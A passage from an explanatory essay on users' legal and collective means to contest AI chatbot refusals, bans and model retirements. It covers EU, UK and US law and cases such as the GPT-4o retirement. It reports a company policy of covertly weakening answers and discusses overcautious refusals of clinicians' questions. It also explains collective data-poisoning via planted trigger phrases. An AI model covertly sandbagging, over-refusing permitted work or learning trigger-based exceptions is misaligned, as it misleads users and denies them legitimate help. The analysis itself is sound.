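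The timetable makes the right harder to use. Under the original Act, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. That summer, the EU amended the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) and postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any of its systems yet. The lender's duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that it is using such a system on them is also delayed, so many applicants won't know there is anything to ask about.

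Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but under the Act it doesn't have to rule on the complainant's own case. The complaint could lead to an investigation that gets a system fixed for everyone, but the complainant might never be told the reasons for the change.

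### Britain, Colorado and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Companies can now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The rules still apply if an employee approves every recommendation without looking, because only meaningful human involvement exempts a decision.

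Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law requires human reconsideration only where it is commercially reasonable. A company could use that phrase to refuse reviews that cost more than the average case is worth, even if a particular applicant has a lot to lose.

California's rules on automated decisions let people opt out in some cases, but a business can instead offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. That authority is a good test of whether a review is real. Many bank loans fall outside the state's privacy law, however, because a federal law already governs the data. Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles loan applicants throughout the United States to the specific reasons for a refusal.

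### Four cases compared

The next table applies these laws to an ordinary consumer in the EU.

| Case | Reasons | Human review | Outside decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a question | Usually no right | Usually no right | A court, but only if the refusal breaks the contract or another law |
| A chatbot silently gives a weaker answer | Consumer law may require the company to disclose the practice | Usually no right | A court, if the service falls short of what the company promised |
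| A company bans a chatbot account | Probably, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | Yes, if the ban is fully automated and seriously affects the user | A court or data protection authority |
| A lender's software denies a loan | Yes | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | A court or data protection authority |

The loan applicant has the strongest legal position, and the person whose question was refused has the weakest. Protection depends mainly on the type of case, so the laws don't cover the rare refusal that matters as much as a loan decision. British law leads to much the same results. Colorado's and California's new rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs and homes, but not ordinary chatbot refusals or bans.

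A banned user can also rely on the contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow the company to close an account only if it determines, acting "reasonably and objectively", that one of the listed grounds applies. Users can sue in their local courts, though few will hire a lawyer over a subscription. A court could consider whether the ban was justified, which an automated appeal may not do.

A user has to discover that an answer was silently weakened before contesting it. Anthropic initially hid its limits on some AI research requests, and a user who got a poor answer could easily have blamed the model's ability. EU consumer law requires digital services to match their contracts and forbids companies from misleading people by leaving out important information. Someone would need evidence to use those rules, perhaps from sending the same question many times through several accounts.

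In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, which had made a user's account harder to find in searches without telling him. The court held that X should have given him reasons under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act and a proper point of contact under Article 12. The ruling doesn't easily apply to chatbots, because X had restricted what the user published, whereas a chatbot that gives a weak answer limits its own output.

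Independent researchers might detect hidden weakening more easily than users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that approved researchers will be able to request data about systemic risks once OpenAI's new duties apply. But the Commission based the designation on search, and it is still unclear whether the chat function will face the same duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess.

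### Whether a successful challenge must change the model

None of these laws requires a company to change its model because one person's challenge succeeded. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to reverse "its decision", meaning the one the user complained about. If the people who posted the Colombian police cartoon had been in the EU, Meta could have complied by restoring their 210 posts while leaving the picture in its image bank.

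The GDPR has a similar limit. A bank that reconsiders an applicant's case and grants the loan has corrected its decision, but it can still use the same model on the next applicant. If the applicant also complains to a data protection authority, the authority can order the bank to change or stop its processing of everyone's data. To do so, it must find that the bank broke the law, and a model can be wrong about one person without being unlawful.

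Dispute bodies have even less power over the rule. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could study the rulings to adjust their filters' thresholds and retrain moderators. The Digital Services Act lists carrying out the rulings as one way the largest platforms can reduce systemic risks, so a regulator could ask why a platform ignores them. Three groups that campaign against hate speech have tried to use the system this way. Appeals Centre Europe could review the content in more than 1,000 of their disputes, and the groups won 68 percent of those. The Centre knew of only a handful of these rulings that the platforms had carried out.

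The duty to assess systemic risks comes closest to requiring a better rule, because it applies to the whole service. OpenAI will have to consider fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information, so thousands of wrongful refusals could in principle count as a risk. But it must also consider public security, minors and mental health, and a cautious company may respond by blocking more. The Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator. Clinicians who want the filter to allow questions about poisoning may do better to send these regulators test results from hundreds of questions than to contest each refusal.

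### Objecting to the use of a complaint as training data

Under the GDPR, people in the EU can object to a company's use of their complaint for training if it contains their personal data and the company relies on "legitimate interests", a common legal ground for training AI without asking permission. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. It would have a stronger case for keeping a jailbreak that someone used to attack hospitals than for keeping a nurse's complaint.

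OpenAI's European terms let the company use feedback to improve its services without paying for it, and that clause doesn't mention the opt-out that covers ordinary conversations. A user who has opted out may therefore still need to object specifically to the use of a rated chat. The terms also state that a contract can't take away rights guaranteed by law.

The right has practical limits. The GDPR no longer covers a complaint once a company has truly anonymised it, and deleting a message does not undo past training. Europe's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion of December 2024 that they could order a company to delete a dataset, or even a model, if it had developed the model unlawfully, but they would be very unlikely to do this over one misused complaint.

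A user may object more to the company labelling a message "harmful" than to it keeping the message. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and to add a statement to incomplete data. If the label is still linked to the nurse's account, she could argue that it is inaccurate because she was treating a patient. The company might reply that the label is a judgement under its own policy, so she can dispute it but has no right to have it corrected. No court has settled how the right applies to a safety classifier's labels.

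The Digital Omnibus would change these rules too. The Commission's proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. Liberties, a civil rights group, warns that companies could then use chat histories without asking permission. After the member states agreed their position, the privacy group noyb accused them of approving "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also describes that position as weakening data protection. But the Commission's version included an unconditional right to object. This would give someone who wants to keep a complaint out of training a stronger right than the present one, which a company can override for compelling reasons. It would do little for people who never learn that the company is using their data.

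A person who objects to training should still be able to appeal. Deciding a complaint and training on it are separate purposes under the GDPR, so a company can do the first without the second. But no law lets a user require a company to learn from a complaint.

Since June 2026, organisations in Britain have had to acknowledge a complaint about their use of personal data within 30 days, look into it and tell the person the outcome. OpenAI promises to review complaints made under Britain's Online Safety Act and consider how the feedback might improve its processes, but it will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share. A British user is therefore entitled to an answer if she complains that a company trained on her feedback, but probably not if she complains that its chatbot wrongly refused her question.

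## Changing the rule through public pressure, collective action and public input

Users with no legal right to an answer can still put pressure on a company to respond. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave an organisation, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company loses money when a user cancels a subscription, but the cancellation doesn't show what went wrong. Complaints explain the problem, but the company can easily ignore them unless it also fears losing customers or looking bad.

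Publishing a complaint limits what the company can do with it. When a nurse presses "Send feedback", staff can label her report or discard it as a duplicate without anyone outside the company noticing. If she and 500 colleagues publish a letter instead, the company can still train on the text, but the public can continue to read their reasons and see whether the company replies. Other people with the same problem also learn that others share it.

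### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, give weakened answers to some requests for help developing advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. The biology and cybersecurity filters, by contrast, showed a notice when they switched a user to another model.

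Anthropic worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore the ban.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

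The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic now considered hiding the limits the wrong trade-off.

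The critics therefore won notice, but Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) keeps the restriction and explains the reasons for it. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, called hiding the limits a serious mistake but defended the restriction as legitimate, even if Anthropic's motive was partly commercial. Notice still helps, because users who see the switch can object or use another model.

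The critics could object so quickly only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. At a rate of 0.03 percent, a person who sent 20 typical requests a day would meet a hidden limit about once every 167 days, and probably wouldn't recognise it. A company that had left the policy out of its system card might have avoided the backlash, so public pressure works poorly without some duty to disclose. The original disclosure also needs to stay available. Anthropic listed the change in a changelog on June 11 but replaced its description of the hidden limits. The original wording is still available in a long excerpt quoted by Willison (2026).

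### The security experts' letter

Three days after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, roughly 100 cybersecurity professionals published a letter demanding that the government reverse the ban. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report behind the order. They argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026).

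The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, but nobody has shown that the letter caused this. Anthropic was working with officials on a new classifier at the same time. The letter may have made it easier for officials to back down, or they may have been waiting for the classifier all along.

The signatories do not seem to have won the argument. They had said the risk was too small to justify the ban, but Fable came back with a filter that blocked routine programming more often.

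### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that consumers lost the older model as soon as their accounts received the new one, with no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some also announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

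OpenAI gave way within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers and watch how many people used it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected, including the restored GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, but this time OpenAI retired the model as planned. Business and education customers kept it inside their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

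Fifteen days' notice was better than none, but most people who had built their work around the model would probably find it short. OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and because newer models now offered the warmth, creative help and adjustable personality that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for.

The first reason depends on which group GPT-4o's users are compared with. OpenAI compared them with all users, but only paying customers could choose the model. If 5 percent of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that even 0.1 percent could be about 100,000 people.

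The second reason looks much like absorption. Supporters explained what they valued in GPT-4o, OpenAI used this feedback to improve its successors, and it then cited the improvements as grounds for retiring GPT-4o. This may have satisfied supporters who wanted a warmer chatbot, but those who wanted GPT-4o itself had helped OpenAI justify retiring it. Supporters did also get six more months with the model and a public explanation, which is more than most people get by submitting a feedback form.

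*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined what the protesters wanted, using 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The data show an association between complaints about lost choice and the language of rights, but that is not enough to establish that losing choice caused the change.

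Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a small AI model to sort them. Among posts with a specific demand, 46 percent asked OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42 percent asked it to keep or restore access to a model. (A post could do both.) Only about 1 percent asked for compensation. These percentages are provisional because Wu has checked the sorting of people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the sorting of their demands.

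Only 2.3 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu takes this as a sign that protesters doubted any replacement would be good enough. It could also mean that people who found a replacement stopped posting under the hashtag.

Critics of the campaign worry that the model produced the loyalty. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a chatbot tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The worry is reasonable, since OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for flattering people, so a company shouldn't treat the size of such a campaign as proof that the model is good for its users. But this doesn't address the complaint about notice. Someone who is unhealthily attached to a chatbot arguably needs more time to adjust, and people who used GPT-4o to run a business needed time for practical reasons.

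### Asking the public before there is a protest

A company can also ask people what they want before they get angry. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, did this for a constitution that applied to a whole chatbot rather than to a filter. Two years later OpenAI did it for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

| | Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | OpenAI's exercise, 2025 |
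|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English |
| Task | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain the ranking |
| Adopted | 95 ideas, in the constitution of a research model | Clearer permission to write political content for a broad audience |
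| Not adopted | Rules with too little support across groups, or that a constitution couldn't implement | Political content tailored to individuals; erotica for adults, which OpenAI deferred |
| Final decision | The researchers | OpenAI's internal review |

In Anthropic's exercise, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a voting method meant to protect minorities. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement:

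score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose group A contains 90 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B support a rule, it has 89.5 percent support overall but scores only 0.38. A rule that 86 percent of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was effectively 0.723, so only the second rule would qualify.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, but it protects only groups that the software detects. If ten clinicians in a group of 700 vote against a rule that everyone else in it supports, they lower the group's rate of agreement by 1.4 percentage points. A constitution written this way could easily forbid discussing poisons without anyone noticing that the few participants who treat poisoned patients had objected.

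The public's rules changed the model. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and scored about the same on language and mathematics. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's version was also more likely to withhold political opinions, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

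The researchers made many of the choices that shaped the result. They wrote the first 21 statements, removed or reworded others, and decided how many ideas to keep. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. They published the data and listed their choices, so other people can dispute those choices.

OpenAI's participants had less control over the agenda, because they ranked answers to prompts the company had chosen. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also warns that it is less likely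 to adopt public proposals for its highest-level rules, which probably include those that matter most to someone blocked from discussing poisons.

OpenAI didn't adopt two of the changes because it thought tailored political content could allow large-scale targeting of individuals and erotica needed more research and product work (LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025). These are sensible reasons for not simply following a survey, since participants judged single answers and didn't have to weigh erotica against children's safety. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). Nobody outside the company can tell whether the survey influenced that decision.

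### Acting together through training data

Some researchers think users could change a model without persuading the company. In 2021 Nicholas Vincent and co-authors used the term "data leverage" for the power people have because companies depend on their data. Users can withhold data, contribute misleading data, or give their data to a competitor.

Withholding data may hurt the people who do it. If clinicians opted out of training to protest a filter, the company would have fewer examples of harmless questions about poisoning, and the next filter might block more of those questions.

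In 2023 Moritz Hardt and co-authors calculated how large a group must be to plant a pattern in a model. Members add a signal, such as an unusual phrase, to their own data and attach the label they want the model to learn. If the model fits its training data as well as possible, the share of later cases with the signal that get the chosen label is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's. Δ measures how strongly other people's data favour a different label, from 0 to 1. Suppose the group supplies 1 percent of the data and Δ is 1, the worst case. If one in 10,000 of the other examples contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. The guarantee falls to about 50 percent if one in 200 contains it, and nearly to zero if one in 100 does. A small group can therefore control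 how a model treats a rare phrase, but has no such guarantee for a common one.

Hardt and co-authors also tested the idea by training language models to identify skills in tens of thousands of résumés, and found that very small groups could succeed. In 2024 Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who added a song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song recommended tens of times as often as similarly rare songs. Later work found that differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data, makes collective action harder. The researchers ran these experiments on their own copies of models, with no company trying to stop the group.

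The theory assumes that the company trains on the group's data and keeps its labels. A chatbot trained on user ratings might roughly meet this assumption, but companies often train safety classifiers on examples they write themselves, with labels they choose. If five hundred nurses added an agreed phrase to every question about ricin, the classifier might never learn from it. If it did learn to allow questions containing the phrase, a poisoner could use the phrase too, and the company would be right to treat it as a jailbreak. Attackers also use this method to poison feedback. It suits fans promoting a song much better than clinicians who want an exception to a safety rule.

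### Leaving for an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. The developer can't retire that copy or add a filter to it. A hospital could also keep patients' details on its own machines. This makes open-weight models the most complete form of exit, and some people in the GPT-4o campaign asked OpenAI to publish that model's weights for this reason.

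OpenAI did not do so before the retirement. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o through the company's developer service, but they still depended on OpenAI. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI stopped offering developers the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the most recent fixed copy still available dated from November 2024, so people attached to a later version could not get it back.

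Leaving for an open model has other drawbacks. A large open model needs expensive hardware and someone to maintain it, although users can pay another company to run it. The model may be worse at the task, and it may have been trained to refuse the same questions. For an individual nurse on a shift, switching to a different chatbot is more realistic. Leaving also doesn't help the people who stay, because if the best-informed critics leave, the company hears fewer good arguments for changing the rule. And if weakly protected models are easy to download, poisoners can switch to them as easily as nurses can.

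The possibility of leaving can still strengthen a complaint. Stan reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2 during the Fable 5 suspension. Security experts who warned that the ban would disarm American defenders could point to an alternative that the US government didn't control.

### Who gets heard

Public pressure favours people who are well known, skilled or willing to post a lot. Anthropic agreed to change the hidden limits in about a day, though they affected very few requests. People with biology questions waited two months for a better filter. Part of the difference is technical, since adding a notice is easier than retraining a filter. But the hidden limits also affected prominent AI researchers who read system cards and get quoted by reporters, whereas an emergency nurse with a biology question lacks the audience and the time to press a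 complaint.

A few people who post often can also look like a large public. The 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's much larger collection averaged almost ten posts each. Surveys such as OpenAI's reduce this problem by including people who would not otherwise speak up, but a general sample of 1,000 people may contain hardly any toxicologists. A company that wants to hear from toxicologists has to recruit them specifically.

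Whether a campaign helps other people depends on what the campaigners ask for. When AI researchers won a notice telling users that a safeguard had weakened an answer, everyone who triggered the safeguard got the notice, including people who had never heard of the dispute. The GPT-4o campaign won a narrower change because OpenAI restored the model only to paying customers. People who had relied on it for free had to pay or lose access.
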